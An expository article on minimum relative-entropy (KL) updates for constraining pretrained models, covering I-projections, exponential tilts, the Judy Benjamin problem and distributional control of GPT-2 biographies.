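# Minimum relative-entropy updates for constraining pretrained models

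## The smallest change to a model that meets a constraint

A minimum relative-entropy update changes a probability distribution to meet a new requirement. Many distributions usually meet the requirement, and the update picks the one closest to the original, as measured by relative entropy, better known in machine learning as Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The method comes from statistics. Applied to a pretrained AI model, it makes precise the common goal of making the model's outputs satisfy a rule, or shifting some statistic of them, while otherwise leaving the model unchanged.

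The method applies to a pretrained model because the model is a probability distribution. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text. The notation a(y) means the probability that the base model (the model before the update) produces the output y. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) let y be any token sequence up to some maximum length, so the set of possible outputs is finite but enormous. The outputs could also be the answers to a single prompt or the paths a robot might follow.

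A requirement on the model defines a set of permitted distributions. Examples are "no output contains a slur" and "half of the biographies describe women", the second of which can't be checked from a single biography. Neither requirement covers grammar, factual knowledge or attention to what the user asked for, so a model that always printed the same harmless sentence would satisfy the first. Khalifa and colleagues point to earlier work in which training on a reward alone raised the average reward but ruined the text. They therefore keep the new model close to the base model, using closeness as a proxy for the good qualities that the requirements leave out.

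### Relative entropy and the I-projection

Kullback and Leibler (1951), in *On information and sufficiency*, extended Claude Shannon's definition of information to a general setting, and the divergence bears their names. For two distributions p and a over the same outputs,

KL(p‖a) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / a(y)],

where the sum runs over all outputs y. In words: draw samples from p, record for each one how much larger log p is than log a, and take the average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. At 0.1 nats, a typical sample from p is only about 1.1 times as likely under p as under a, so an observer would need a good many samples to tell which model was running.

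The order of the two arguments matters. KL(p‖a) is infinite if p gives some probability to an output that a never produces, but an output that a produces and p never does contributes zero. Many papers call one order "forward" and the other "reverse", but these labels don't always show which argument comes first. Khalifa and colleagues call KL(p‖a) forward and KL(π‖a), where π is the model they train, reverse, although the new model comes first in both. Writing out both arguments avoids this ambiguity.

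Csiszár (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, named the minimising distribution the I-projection. The I-projection of a onto a set of permitted distributions is the member p with the smallest KL(p‖a). Csiszár proved that it exists whenever the set is convex (any mixture of two permitted distributions is also permitted), contains its own boundary, and has at least one member at finite divergence from a. It is unique because KL(p‖a) is strictly convex in p. If two different distributions tied for closest, their half-and-half mixture would be closer.

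One reason to minimise relative entropy rather than some other measure of distance is an argument from consistency, which Shore (1985) summarises in *Relative Entropy, Probabilistic Inference, and AI*. Shore credits Kullback with introducing the minimisation as a general method of inference. The argument requires a method for revising probabilities to meet four conditions. It must give a unique answer, not depend on the choice of coordinates, treat independent systems the same whether they are handled separately or together, and treat a self-contained subset of the possibilities the same whether it is handled alone or within the whole. Any method that minimises some function and meets these conditions gives the same answers as minimising relative entropy.

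That argument is about what to believe, and philosophers dispute it, partly because of a puzzle about a lost soldier named Judy Benjamin. An engineer who deliberately changes a model is not estimating an unknown truth, so the argument only partly applies. The last condition still applies, and in effect it requires that a rule about some outputs not change the relative probabilities of the others. This is very close to what people want when they ask for a small change.

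### A hard constraint gives conditioning

Take first a hard constraint, a rule that every single output must satisfy. A filter b encodes it: b(y) is 1 if the output y is permitted and 0 if it is not. The acceptance rate Z is the probability that an output of the base model passes the filter,

Z = Σ a(y) b(y).

The I-projection is what one gets by deleting the forbidden outputs and rescaling the rest so that they sum to one:

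p(y) = a(y) b(y) / Z.

This is ordinary conditioning, the base model's distribution given that the output passes. The proof takes a line. Let q be any distribution that puts all its probability on permitted outputs. On those outputs a(y) equals Z × p(y), so

KL(q‖a) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / (Z p(y))] = KL(q‖p) − log Z.

The last term is the same for every q, and the other term reaches its minimum, zero, when q equals p. So p is the closest distribution to a that satisfies the constraint, and its divergence from a is KL(p‖a) = −log Z.

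For example, a base model might assign probabilities 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10 to the four possible answers to a prompt, the last of which is harmful. Excluding the harmful answer leaves a total probability of Z = 0.9. Dividing the other three probabilities by Z gives 0.556, 0.278 and 0.167, and the relative entropy of this new distribution with respect to the base model is −log 0.9, or 0.105 nats.

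Other distributions also obey the rule. Moving the whole 0.10 to the first answer gives 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, with a relative entropy of 0.109 nats from the original model. Giving the first answer every time raises the relative entropy to 0.693 nats. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, starts an argument about training from this point. A reward of 1 for each permitted output and 0 for each forbidden one gives all three distributions the same perfect score, so it does not favour the one that keeps the model's variety, which is the one the I-projection selects.

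Two guarantees follow from the formula. The first is that any two permitted outputs y and y′ keep the same probability ratio as in the base model, because p(y) and p(y′) both carry the factor 1/Z. If one permitted answer was twice as likely as another before the update, it still is afterward.

The second guarantee is that no output or group of outputs becomes more than 1/Z times as likely as before. This limits how much the update can increase the rate of bad outputs that the filter misses. Suppose the base model produces one kind of these outputs once in a million times. With Z = 0.9, the update can raise that rate to at most 1.11 in a million. With Z = 0.001, the limit is one in a thousand, which may be too high.

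Neither guarantee keeps averages fixed. If the first and fourth answers are in French, excluding the fourth lowers the share of French from 0.60 to 0.556, even though the constraint has nothing to do with language. Any trait that is more common among the forbidden outputs than among the allowed ones becomes less frequent.

### A constraint on an average gives an exponential tilt

Now suppose the requirement concerns the expected value of some feature f(y) over all outputs, and that this average must equal m. The feature might be a toxicity score, or an indicator that is 1 for harmful answers and 0 for others. The I-projection in this case is an exponential tilt of the base model,

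p(y) = a(y) exp(λ f(y)) / N(λ),

where N(λ) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. A positive λ shifts probability towards outputs with a high value of the feature, and a negative λ shifts it away.

The derivation resembles the earlier one. Taking logarithms of the formula gives log [p(y)/a(y)] = λ f(y) − log N(λ). Average both sides over any distribution q whose mean feature value is m, and the right-hand side becomes λm − log N(λ), the same number for every such q. Hence

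KL(q‖a) = KL(q‖p) + λm − log N(λ).

Only KL(q‖p) depends on q, and it is zero when q = p. But p must be in the permitted set, so λ must be the value at which the tilted distribution has average m. That average increases with λ, so at most one value works, and a numerical search can find it. With several features, the exponent becomes the sum λ₁f₁(y) + λ₂f₂(y) + …, with one λ for each constraint.

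When the feature is a yes-or-no indicator, no search is necessary. Dymetman gives closed formulas for the tilt and for its cost. If the base model produces the feature with probability h, and the requirement is m, then

λ = log [m/(1−m)] − log [h/(1−h)],

which is the change in the log-odds of the feature. The cost is m log(m/h) + (1−m) log[(1−m)/(1−h)].

In the example with four answers, a constraint might cap the harmful answer's probability at 0.02. This is an inequality, so a base model that already satisfies it needs no update. For a model that exceeds the cap, Csiszár and Shields (2004) show in *Information Theory and Statistics* that the closest permitted distribution is the tilt that meets the limit exactly. (They treat a lower bound, and a cap on f is a lower bound on −f.) Here λ is about −1.695. The total probability of the three harmless answers rises from 0.90 to 0.98, so each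 answer's probability grows by a factor of 1.089. The relative entropy of the updated model from the base model is 0.051 nats.

| | Base model | Harmful answer excluded | Harmful answer capped at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.50 | 0.556 | 0.544 |
| Second answer | 0.25 | 0.278 | 0.272 |
| Third answer | 0.15 | 0.167 | 0.163 |
| Fourth answer (harmful) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.02 |
| KL from the base model, in nats | 0 | 0.105 | 0.051 |

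The cap removes four fifths of the harmful probability with about half the relative entropy needed to remove all of it. The ratios among the harmless answers also stay the same here, because those answers share one feature value. In general, a tilt multiplies the ratio between two outputs' probabilities by exp(λ × the difference in their feature values), so it preserves the ratio only when those values are equal. If the feature were a graded toxicity score, almost every ratio would change a little.

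Conditioning is the extreme case of tilting. As λ goes to minus infinity in the example, the harmful answer's probability goes to zero and the tilted distribution approaches the filtered one. Khalifa and colleagues state both solutions in one theorem, which also covers mixed requirements such as "every text is about sports, and half of them mention a woman".

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) compare the two solutions in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. They want to show people what kind of image activates a given internal feature of a vision model, using images that still look natural. Truncation keeps only images whose activation exceeds a threshold, while the tilt requires only a high average activation. They prove that when both reach the same average, the tilt is never further from the distribution of natural images than the truncated distribution. This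 follows almost immediately, because the tilt is by construction the closest of all distributions with that average, and the truncated distribution is one of them. In a two-dimensional toy problem, they measured the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. At the most demanding setting, it was 0.51 for the tilt and 0.62 for the truncation.

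A tilt changes the model less because it leaves some outputs below the threshold. The smaller change is a good reason to use a tilt when the average matters, but not when enforcing a safety rule, because those outputs may be the ones that cause harm.

### The Pythagorean identity

Both derivations contain a fact with uses of its own. Call a set of distributions linear if fixed averages define it. A hard constraint counts, since it says that the filter b has average 1. If p is the I-projection of a onto a linear set, then every member c of that set satisfies

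KL(c‖a) = KL(c‖p) + KL(p‖a).

Csiszár, and later Csiszár and Shields, interpreted this as a version of Pythagoras' theorem, with KL divergence in place of squared distance. The path from a to p meets the permitted set at a right angle, and c is another point in the set.

The identity splits the relative entropy between any compliant model and the original into the minimum that the constraint requires and an excess. In the four-answer example, the distribution that moved the whole 0.10 to the first answer had a relative entropy of 0.109 nats, of which 0.105 was required and 0.004 was excess. For the model that always gives the first answer, the required part is also 0.105 nats but the excess is 0.588, so most of the change in that model was unnecessary for avoiding harm.

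For convex sets that are not linear, such as those defined by caps, the equals sign becomes "greater than or equal to". For example, full exclusion satisfies the cap of 0.02, and its divergence from the original model is 0.105 nats. The divergence of the capped solution from the original model (0.051) and that of full exclusion from the capped solution (0.020) add up to only 0.071 nats.

The identity also implies that updating a model in stages gives the same result as applying the final constraint to the original model. If a developer first excludes the fourth answer and later the third as well, the second permitted set lies inside the first. For every c in the inner set, KL(c‖a) and KL(c‖p) differ by the constant KL(p‖a), so the same c minimises both. In the example, both methods give probabilities of 0.667 and 0.333. The divergences also add: 0.105 for the first step and 0.182 for the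 second sum to 0.288 before rounding, which is −log 0.75. Csiszár proved more generally that successive projections onto nested sets give the same result as projecting directly onto the inner set whenever the identity holds on the outer set.

The requirements must be nested, meaning that each step keeps the earlier requirements when it adds a new one. A developer can easily lose this nesting by projecting onto only the newest requirement. Suppose the first requirement fixes the harmful answer's probability at 0.02, and a later one fixes the first answer's at 0.40. Projecting the capped distribution onto the second requirement alone multiplies the other three probabilities by 1.317, which raises the harmful one from 0.02 to 0.026. To meet both requirements, the developer can either impose them together at the second step, which gives 0.40, 0.3625, 0.2175 and 0.02, or project onto each in turn,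 repeatedly. Csiszár proved that on a finite set of outputs this cycle converges to the same distribution as imposing all the requirements together, provided that they are linear and that some distribution meets them all without using outputs that have zero probability under the base model.

KL divergence is not a true distance, and Csiszár warns against relying on geometric pictures. For example, if p is the projection of a, a point halfway along the straight line from a to p need not also project to p.

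### When no solution exists

The update fails when the base model gives the permitted set zero probability. Then Z = 0, the formula for conditioning divides by zero, and every permitted distribution has infinite divergence from a. The method only reweights outputs the base model can already produce, so it cannot teach a model to prove a theorem when every proof of it has zero probability under a.

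Constraints on averages fail in the same way if the required value lies outside the range that the base model's outputs can reach. If all the biographies it can produce describe men, no reweighting will make half of them describe women. Constraints may also contradict one another, which leaves the permitted set empty. A strict inequality can leave the problem without a minimum. If the harmful answer must have a probability strictly below 0.02, permitted distributions can have a relative entropy as close to 0.051 nats as one likes, but none has the lowest. Requiring a probability of at most 0.02 fixes this.

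Language models seldom run into the case Z = 0 exactly, because their final step normally gives every token some positive probability. In practice, the concern is a very small Z. If one output in a million passes the filter, the update exists, but its relative entropy from the base model is 13.8 nats, and it makes each surviving output a million times as likely as before. The ratios among the survivors remain those of the base model, but there is little reason to trust them, because the base model hardly ever produced these outputs.

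### Choosing a target and fitting a model to it

So far p is only a formula, and generating text from it is a separate and usually harder problem. Khalifa and colleagues deliberately split the work into two steps. The first finds the target distribution p, whose formula can be used directly to compute how much more likely one text is than another. But a language model writes one token at a time, and the formula doesn't directly give the probability of the next token, which depends on how many of the possible continuations will eventually pass the filter. The second step therefore trains a new model π to imitate p.

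It may be impossible for π to imitate p perfectly. Dymetman notes that even simple filters can produce a target that no standard language model represents exactly, and that training may also fail to find the best achievable model. When π cannot match p everywhere, where it falls short depends on how the difference between them is measured.

A mass-covering fit minimises KL(p‖π), which averages over samples from the target p, so the penalty is heavy wherever the target has outputs that π lacks. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, explains that this penalty grows without limit as π's probability for an output in the target goes to zero. A mode-seeking fit minimises KL(π‖p), which averages over samples from π. An output that π never produces therefore adds nothing to the sum, however common it is in the target. This fit penalises π for producing outputs that the target excludes,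 and the penalty is infinite if π gives any probability to an output that p rules out entirely.

In the four-answer example, the target p assigns the answers probabilities of 0.556, 0.278, 0.167 and 0. Suppose π can only be the base model or a model that always gives the first answer. KL(p‖π) is 0.105 for the base model and infinite for the one-answer model. KL(π‖p) is infinite for the base model, because it sometimes gives the harmful answer, and 0.588 for the one-answer model. The mass-covering fit, which minimizes KL(p‖π), therefore picks the base model, even though it gives the harmful answer one time in ten. The mode-seeking fit, which minimizes KL(π‖p), picks the one-answer model, which never gives two of the three good answers.

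Dymetman ran a slightly larger version. The outputs are the 27 three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. About 35% of the base model's outputs are valid. The trained model conditions each token only on the previous one, so it cannot in general match the third token to the first, and therefore cannot represent the target.

The best mass-covering fit produces varied sequences, but only 39% of them are valid. For the other direction, Dymetman could not fit a model to the filtered target, because KL(π‖p) is infinite for any model that gives every sequence some probability. The usual substitute is a tilt towards validity with a large but finite λ. KL-regularised fine-tuning, the standard way to train a model on a reward while limiting how far it drifts, is equivalent to this. At λ = 5, the fitted model put 97% of its probability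 on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At λ = 10, it put 97% on one of them. The six valid sequences it dropped make up about 49% of the target.

Dymetman criticizes the mode-seeking fit, and the diversity results support that criticism. But the best mass-covering fit only raises validity from 35% to 39%, which would be the worse failure for a safety rule. The experiment also deliberately limits the model to one token of memory. A large language model can represent far more, so both errors should be smaller. They may not be negligible, though, because when Dymetman removed the memory restriction so that the model could represent the target, training by gradient steps from the base model still collapsed at large λ.

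The two fits also need different samples for training. A mode-seeking fit learns from the trained model's own outputs, which are always available, while a mass-covering fit needs samples from the target, p. For a hard constraint, sampling from the base model and discarding whatever fails the filter gives exact samples from p, at an average of 1/Z attempts each. This takes little extra compute when Z = 0.9 but is impractical when Z is one in a million. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), which proposes a method for keeping the reasoning of language models diverse, therefore overstates the difficulty for hard constraints when it calls sampling from the target intractable. Khalifa and colleagues avoid exact sampling by drawing from a stand-in model and weighting each text by how much more likely it is under the target than under the stand-in. They replace the stand-in with a better one as training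 goes on.

If KL(p‖π) is below δ, then no output's probability is off by more than √(δ/2). *TMPO* also claims that only the mass-covering fit has this guarantee, but the bound holds with the arguments swapped too, because it rests on an inequality about total variation distance, which is symmetric. A small divergence in either direction therefore keeps every output's probability close to its target in absolute terms, but it does not make the other divergence small. In the four-answer example, the base model is off by no more than 0.10 on any answer and its KL(p‖π) is 0.105, yet its KL(π‖p) is infinite because it gives probability 0.10 to the harmful answer and the target gives it zero.

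"Covering" can also mislead because a fit covers its target, which need not resemble the base model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that supervised fine-tuning, a mass-covering fit to a set of example texts, makes a model forget more than reinforcement learning, a mode-seeking fit. In its account, spreading probability over the new examples takes it away from the model's old abilities, while a mode-seeking fit can move towards the new behaviour and leave the old in place. The target in supervised fine-tuning is a new collection of texts, which need not contain everything the base model could do. An I-projection, by contrast, contains every permitted output of the base model in its old proportions, so a model that covers it well keeps those outputs and proportions.

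## A constraint on a conditional probability: the Judy Benjamin problem

Other measures of how far a model has moved can give different updates from relative entropy. Suppose a developer excludes the harmful answer in the four-answer example by minimising the sum of squared differences between old and new probabilities. The removed 0.10 is then split equally among the other three answers, giving 0.533, 0.283 and 0.183. This makes the first answer 2.9 times as likely as the third, down from 3.3 times. In a language model, the same method would spread the removed probability evenly over all permitted texts, nearly all of which are gibberish.

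### Why relative entropy

Shore and Johnson's 1980 consistency argument, which Shore summarises, rules out squared differences because they change the proportions among outputs that the rule does not concern. KL(a‖p), which swaps the arguments of KL(p‖a), preserves those proportions but fails the condition on independent systems. Suppose half of a model's outputs are in English, half are formal, and the two traits are independent. A developer wants 80% of outputs to be in English and 80% to be formal. Minimising KL(p‖a) keeps the traits independent, because a tilt on two features is a product of two separate exponentials, so 64% of outputs have both traits. Minimising KL(a‖p) raises that share to 67%. Formality is then more common among English outputs (84%) than among the rest (64%), although neither requirement linked the two.

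Some researchers think the axioms prove less than this. Grove and Halpern (2013), in *Probability Update*, call such criteria plausible but "certainly not compelling". Krobel and Jizba (2019), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, argue that Shore and Johnson's conditions admit a one-parameter family of entropies, so consistency would narrow the choice to that family but not to a single entropy.

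Minimising the relative entropy KL(p‖a) also agrees with the usual rules for revising probabilities wherever those rules apply. For a hard constraint, it gives conditioning. Richard Jeffrey extended conditioning to evidence that leaves some doubt, such as a glimpse of something by candlelight. Jeffrey's rule divides the possibilities into cases that don't overlap, gives each case its new probability, and keeps the old proportions inside each case. The cap in the four-answer example applied this rule to two cases, the harmful answer and the three harmless ones. Hughes and van Fraassen (2022), in *Symmetry Arguments in Probability Kinematics*, argue from symmetry alone that conditioning and Jeffrey's rule are the only admissible rules in the situations they cover. Minimising KL(a‖p) also leads to Jeffrey's rule, so agreement with that rule isn't a reason to prefer either direction.

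The conditional limit theorem gives a more concrete reason. Suppose someone rolls a fair die a thousand times and the average is 4.5 rather than the expected 3.5. The six faces most likely came up with frequencies near 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347, which is the exponential tilt of the fair die to an average of 4.5. The probability that n independent draws from the distribution a have frequencies q is roughly exp(−n × KL(q‖a)), so among all frequencies with the right average, those closest to a in relative entropy account for most of the probability. With a thousand draws, frequencies 0.01 nats further from a are about 22,000 times less likely.

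For a generative model, one could therefore reach the I-projection by generating large batches of outputs from the base model, discarding every batch whose average misses the requirement, and picking one output at random from a batch that remains. As the batches grow, the distribution of that output approaches p. In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern are mostly critical of minimum relative-entropy updating, but they accept this justification and note that many of the method's successful applications involve an observed average over a large sample.

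### Judy Benjamin's message

In *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*, van Fraassen (1981) tested the rule on a story adapted from the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin, a soldier of the Blue Army, is lost during war games. She gives probability 1/2 to being in Blue territory and 1/4 to being in each half of Red territory, the Headquarters Company area and the Second Company area. Her own headquarters then tells her by radio that it doesn't know whether she is in Red territory, but that if she is, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the Headquarters Company area. The problem is to decide what probability she should now give to being in Blue territory.

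The message fixes a conditional probability, not a plain average or a set of new probabilities for separate cases, but Gaifman (2012), in *Deceptive Updating and Minimal Information Methods*, shows how to rewrite it as a constraint on an average. The constraint uses a feature worth 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 in the Headquarters half of Red, −0.75 in the other half, and 0 in Blue. Its average is zero exactly when the Headquarters half holds three quarters of Red's probability. The solution is therefore an exponential tilt, and the two halves of Red reach odds of 3 to 1 when λ = log 3. The tilt multiplies the Headquarters half by 3^0.25 = 1.316 and the other half by 3^−0.75 = 0.439, and leaves Blue unchanged. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.351 for the Headquarters half, 0.117 for the other half and 0.533 for Blue, so Judy has become more confident that she is on friendly ground.

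To see why, let x be the new probability of Red. The divergence from Judy's old beliefs splits into two parts,

KL(p‖a) = [x log(x/0.5) + (1−x) log((1−x)/0.5)] + x d,

where d is the divergence inside Red, from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 3 to 1:

d = 0.75 log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 log(0.25/0.5) = 0.131.

The bracket is the relative entropy from changing Red's total probability, and x d is the relative entropy from redistributing probability within Red. At x = 0.5 the bracket and its derivative are both zero, so reducing x slightly barely raises the bracket, while x d falls in proportion to x. The minimum is therefore below 0.5. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero shows that, for any conditional constraint of this kind, the odds of the condition are multiplied by exp(−d). Judy's odds of being in Red go from 1 to 0.877, so the probability of Blue rises to 1/1.877, or 0.533. The minimum relative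 entropy is 0.0633 nats, only slightly less than the 0.0654 from leaving Blue at 1/2.

Grove and Halpern report that van Fraassen put the question to many seminars and conference audiences, who overwhelmingly answered that the probability of Blue should stay at 1/2 rather than rise, since the message concerns only what holds if Judy is in Red. Under the minimum relative-entropy update, a more extreme message raises the probability of Blue further. If the officer had said 7/8, it would rise to about 0.58, and it approaches 2/3 as the stated probability approaches 1. Van Fraassen remarked that Judy seems to indulge in wishful thinking, more strongly as the danger grows.

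The direction of the change is harder to defend than its size. Because d is positive whenever the announced odds differ from even, every such message raises the probability of Blue, including one that puts Judy in the Second Company half. Grove and Halpern ask what she should do if she knows such a message is coming but not which odds it will state. She could then raise her confidence in Blue before hearing it. McCutcheon, in *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin*, calls this a violation of reflection, the principle that a person's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later.

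Peter Williams gave the best defense of the rule, which van Fraassen added in a footnote when the paper was already in press. If the officer says that the probability is 1, Judy learns in effect that she is not in the Second Company half of Red. Ordinary conditioning then removes that quarter and raises Blue from 1/2 to 2/3, which is also the limit of the rule's answer as the stated probability approaches 1. Anyone who keeps Blue at 1/2 for every probability below 1 must either accept a sudden jump at 1 or deny that a report of probability 1 means what it seems to mean.

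### When the update agrees with conditioning

Grove and Halpern deny this. They treat the message as a fact about the officer's beliefs, which Judy can condition on if she has probabilities for what the officer might believe. In their model, the officer always reports only the odds within Red. Judy trusts the officer and considers every assignment of probabilities to the four quarters of the map equally likely to be the officer's. The probability of Blue then stays at 1/2 whatever the message. This holds even for a reported probability of 1, because learning that the officer's conditional probability is very close to 1 is a different event from learning that Judy is not in the Second Company half.

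McCutcheon finds the model unrealistic. It makes the officer's probability for Blue over 390 times as likely to lie between 0.267 and 0.268 as between 0 and 0.001, though an officer with good evidence that the patrol is in Red would have a probability in the second interval. McCutcheon argues that in the limiting case the probability of Blue should be between 1/2 and 2/3, and doubts that an exact answer exists, because the story leaves out how the officer decides what to report.

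Grünwald and Halpern explain this dependence on the informant in general terms by comparing updating in a naive space, which lists only the states of the world, with conditioning in a richer space that also lists what the informant would have said in each state. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks door 1 and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat. Conditioning on "not door 3" in the naive space makes doors 1 and 2 equally likely. This is wrong because the host had to open door 3 if the car was behind door 2 but had a choice if it was behind door 1. Naive conditioning works only if the probability of receiving the message is the same in every state that the message allows. Jeffrey's rule needs a similar condition within each of its cases.

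For minimum relative entropy, they found no such condition that could hold in general. They studied two possible messages that each give new probabilities for the same two overlapping sets. The update cannot match conditioning in a richer space for both messages unless each one reduces to Jeffrey's rule, which happens for a vanishingly small share of the possible messages. They also cite an earlier proof by Teddy Seidenfeld that covers conditional probabilities like Judy's. One can see the difficulty without the proof, because in any richer space Judy's probabilities of Blue after the possible messages must average to her probability before them. They cannot average to 1/2 if every message with uneven odds raises the probability of Blue above 1/2.

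The rule can still be defended for some kinds of evidence. McCutcheon (2019), in *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin*, reports that Anubav Vasudevan interprets the rule as charity towards the informant, with Judy assuming that the report leaves out nothing relevant. The limit theorem also supplies a case where 0.533 is correct. In this case, headquarters drops thousands of patrols at random, half of them on average in Blue, and then learns that at least three quarters of the patrols in Red landed in the Headquarters half. A small group in Red is more likely than a large one to reach that split by chance, so the finding is evidence that fewer patrols than usual landed in Red, and the Blue share will be close to 0.533. But Judy is one soldier with one message, and nothing in her story makes that message a report about a large sample.

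Another solution is to change the divergence. Douven and Romeijn, in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* (2011), argue that Jeffrey's rule can handle the message after all, with Blue as one case that keeps its probability of 1/2, and that the distance function KL(a‖p) supports this answer. Swapping the arguments weights the divergence within Red by Red's old probability, which is fixed at 1/2, so lowering Red's new probability no longer reduces that term. However, a developer who switched to KL(a‖p) to avoid this side effect would introduce the failure with independent traits described above.

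### A generator that picks its own topic

A developer who constrains a model has no informant whose habits matter, so the complaint about reflection has no force. The arithmetic still applies, though, and what shifts is the subject matter of the model's outputs. Take a model that writes its own questions and answers, perhaps as practice material for students. Medical answers make up 20% of its output, and 10% of them are bad. The developer requires that only 1% of medical answers be bad. Here

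d = 0.01 log(0.01/0.10) + 0.99 log(0.99/0.90) = 0.0713,

so the odds of a medical answer fall from 0.25 to 0.25 × exp(−0.0713) = 0.2328, and the medical share falls from 20% to 18.9%.

| | Base model | Smallest change | Smallest change with topic shares fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good medical answers | 18.0% | 18.7% | 19.8% |
| Bad medical answers | 2.0% | 0.19% | 0.20% |
| Other topics | 80.0% | 81.1% | 80.0% |
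| KL from the base model, in nats | 0 | 0.0139 | 0.0143 |

The bad answers lose 1.8 percentage points, of which 1.1 go to other topics and only 0.7 to good medical answers. Few users would notice a change of this size. But the factor exp(−d) shrinks quickly when the required behavior is rare. If 1% of the medical answers cite a source and the developer wants 99% of them to, d is 4.5 and the medical share falls from 20% to 0.28%. The update removes most medical answers because doing so has a relative entropy of 0.22 nats, compared with 0.90 for keeping the medical share at 20% and adding the citations.

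The effect disappears when the model doesn't choose the topic. A chatbot answers prompts that its users write, and the developer can project the distribution of answers separately for each prompt. If w(x) is the share of users who send prompt x, the total divergence is the sum over prompts of w(x) × KL(p(·|x)‖a(·|x)), where the dot stands for the possible answers. Training cannot change w(x), so no probability can move from medical prompts to others, and minimising the sum means minimising each term separately. For a medical prompt with a 10% rate of bad answers, the update divides the probability of bad answers by ten and multiplies the probability of good answers by 1.1. The distribution of answers to other prompts doesn't change, and the medical share stays at 20%. For the model that writes its own questions, the developer can get the same result by adding a second constraint that holds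 the medical share at 20%, which increases the divergence by 0.0004 nats.

The drift can still occur within a single prompt if the requirement depends on something the model controls, such as whether to answer at all. Suppose the model refuses a certain medical question 20% of the time, and 10% of its answers are bad. By the same formula, requiring that only 1% of its answers be bad raises the refusal rate to 21.2%. To keep the refusal rate at 20%, the developer has to add a separate constraint.

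## Constraints on averages: rebalancing the biographies GPT-2 writes

Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. When the model wrote biographies without a prompt, only about 7% were about women, compared with about 19% on the English Wikipedia. They wanted to raise the share to 50% while changing the model no more than necessary, so their ideal model was an exponential tilt of the fine-tuned one.

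Their method, Generation with Distributional Control (GDC), introduced this approach for neural language models, though parts of it are older. Rosenfeld, Chen and Zhu applied exponential tilts to whole sentences in 2001, without neural networks, and GDC's training algorithm adapts one that Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman published in 2019. GDC added a single procedure that handles hard constraints, constraints on averages, and combinations of the two.

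### Finding λ from samples

The developer first chooses the features and their required averages. In these experiments, the features were simple rules. A biography counts as being about a woman based on the share of its pronouns that are female. It counts as being about a scientist if it contains a word from a list that includes "astronomer", "historian" and "student". The method constrains only what these rules measure, which may not match who the biography describes. One biography in the paper introduces "an american actress" but then uses "he", so it doesn't count as being about a woman.

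The next step is to find λ. For a single yes-or-no feature, the closed formula gives λ = 2.53 for a base rate of 7.4% and a goal of 50%, so the tilt gives each biography of a woman 12.5 times the weight of any other. For several features that may overlap there is no such formula, and GDC estimates the λs from samples. It draws 20,000 texts y₁, y₂, … from the base model and estimates the average of f under the tilt as

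Σ exp(λ f(yⱼ)) f(yⱼ) / Σ exp(λ f(yⱼ)),

where both sums run over the samples. This is self-normalised importance sampling. Samples from one distribution stand in for samples from another, with weights to correct the difference, and dividing by the total weight removes the need to know the normalising constant N(λ). The developer draws the samples only once, because a change in λ changes only the weights. Gradient descent then adjusts λ until the estimate is close to the required average. For one feature, the average rises with λ at a rate equal to the feature's variance under the tilt, as Zhou and colleagues show in their proof.

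The estimate is unreliable when a feature is rare, because it depends on very few samples. Of 20,000 biographies, about 1,480 are about women, and random variation in that number shifts the tilt's true share of women by less than one percentage point. Now suppose the developer wants only scientists, half of them women. Scientists make up 1.2% of the base model's biographies, or about 240 of the 20,000. If women are as rare among them as elsewhere, only about 18 samples are women scientists, and these must carry half the total weight. The typical error in the tilt's share of women is then about six percentage points. If no sample had the feature, no value of λ would meet the requirement.

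Adding features has a similar effect even when each is common. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, simulated a model with many independent features, each present in half of the outputs, and required each to be present in 80%. With more than 30 features, an estimate from 100,000 samples usually had no solution. With 100 features, for example, a weighted average of the samples can reach 80% on every feature only if at least one sample has 80 or more of them, and each sample has about a one in 1.8 billion chance of that.

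### Training a model towards the tilt

Once the λs are known, the unnormalised score of the target p is P(y) = a(y) exp(λ f(y)), or P(y) = a(y) b(y) for a hard constraint. GDC then trains a new model π by distributional policy gradient, which makes a mass-covering fit to p without needing samples from it.

With samples from p, one could simply train π to make them more likely. GDC draws each text y from a stand-in sampler q instead and changes π's parameters in proportion to

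[P(y) / q(y)] × ∇ log π(y),

where ∇ log π(y) is the direction that increases the log-probability of y fastest. The ratio gives a large step for a text that is much more likely under the target than under q, and no step for a forbidden text. If q were equal to p, every text would have the same ratio, and the procedure would be ordinary supervised training.

Both q and π start as copies of the base model. After every 20,480 samples, the algorithm estimates KL(p‖π) and KL(p‖q), and if π is closer to the target, a copy of π replaces q. To test this step, Khalifa and colleagues trained models to include "US", "Paris" or "Vampire" in every text, words that the base model uses in roughly one text in 100, 1,000 and 10,000, respectively. Training with a fixed q was much slower, and the gap was larger for rarer words. At one text in 10,000, only about one in five batches of 2,048 contains the word,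 so most batches provide no training signal for π. Once π has begun to use the word and has replaced q, nearly every batch contains examples.

### Seventeen hard constraints

Methods that maximise a reward can't express a requirement on an average, so the comparison with them used 17 hard constraints. Nine required a particular word, four required a word from a topic list (kitchens, fantasy, politics or computers), and four required a classifier to label the text "positive", "very positive", "very negative" or "clickbait".

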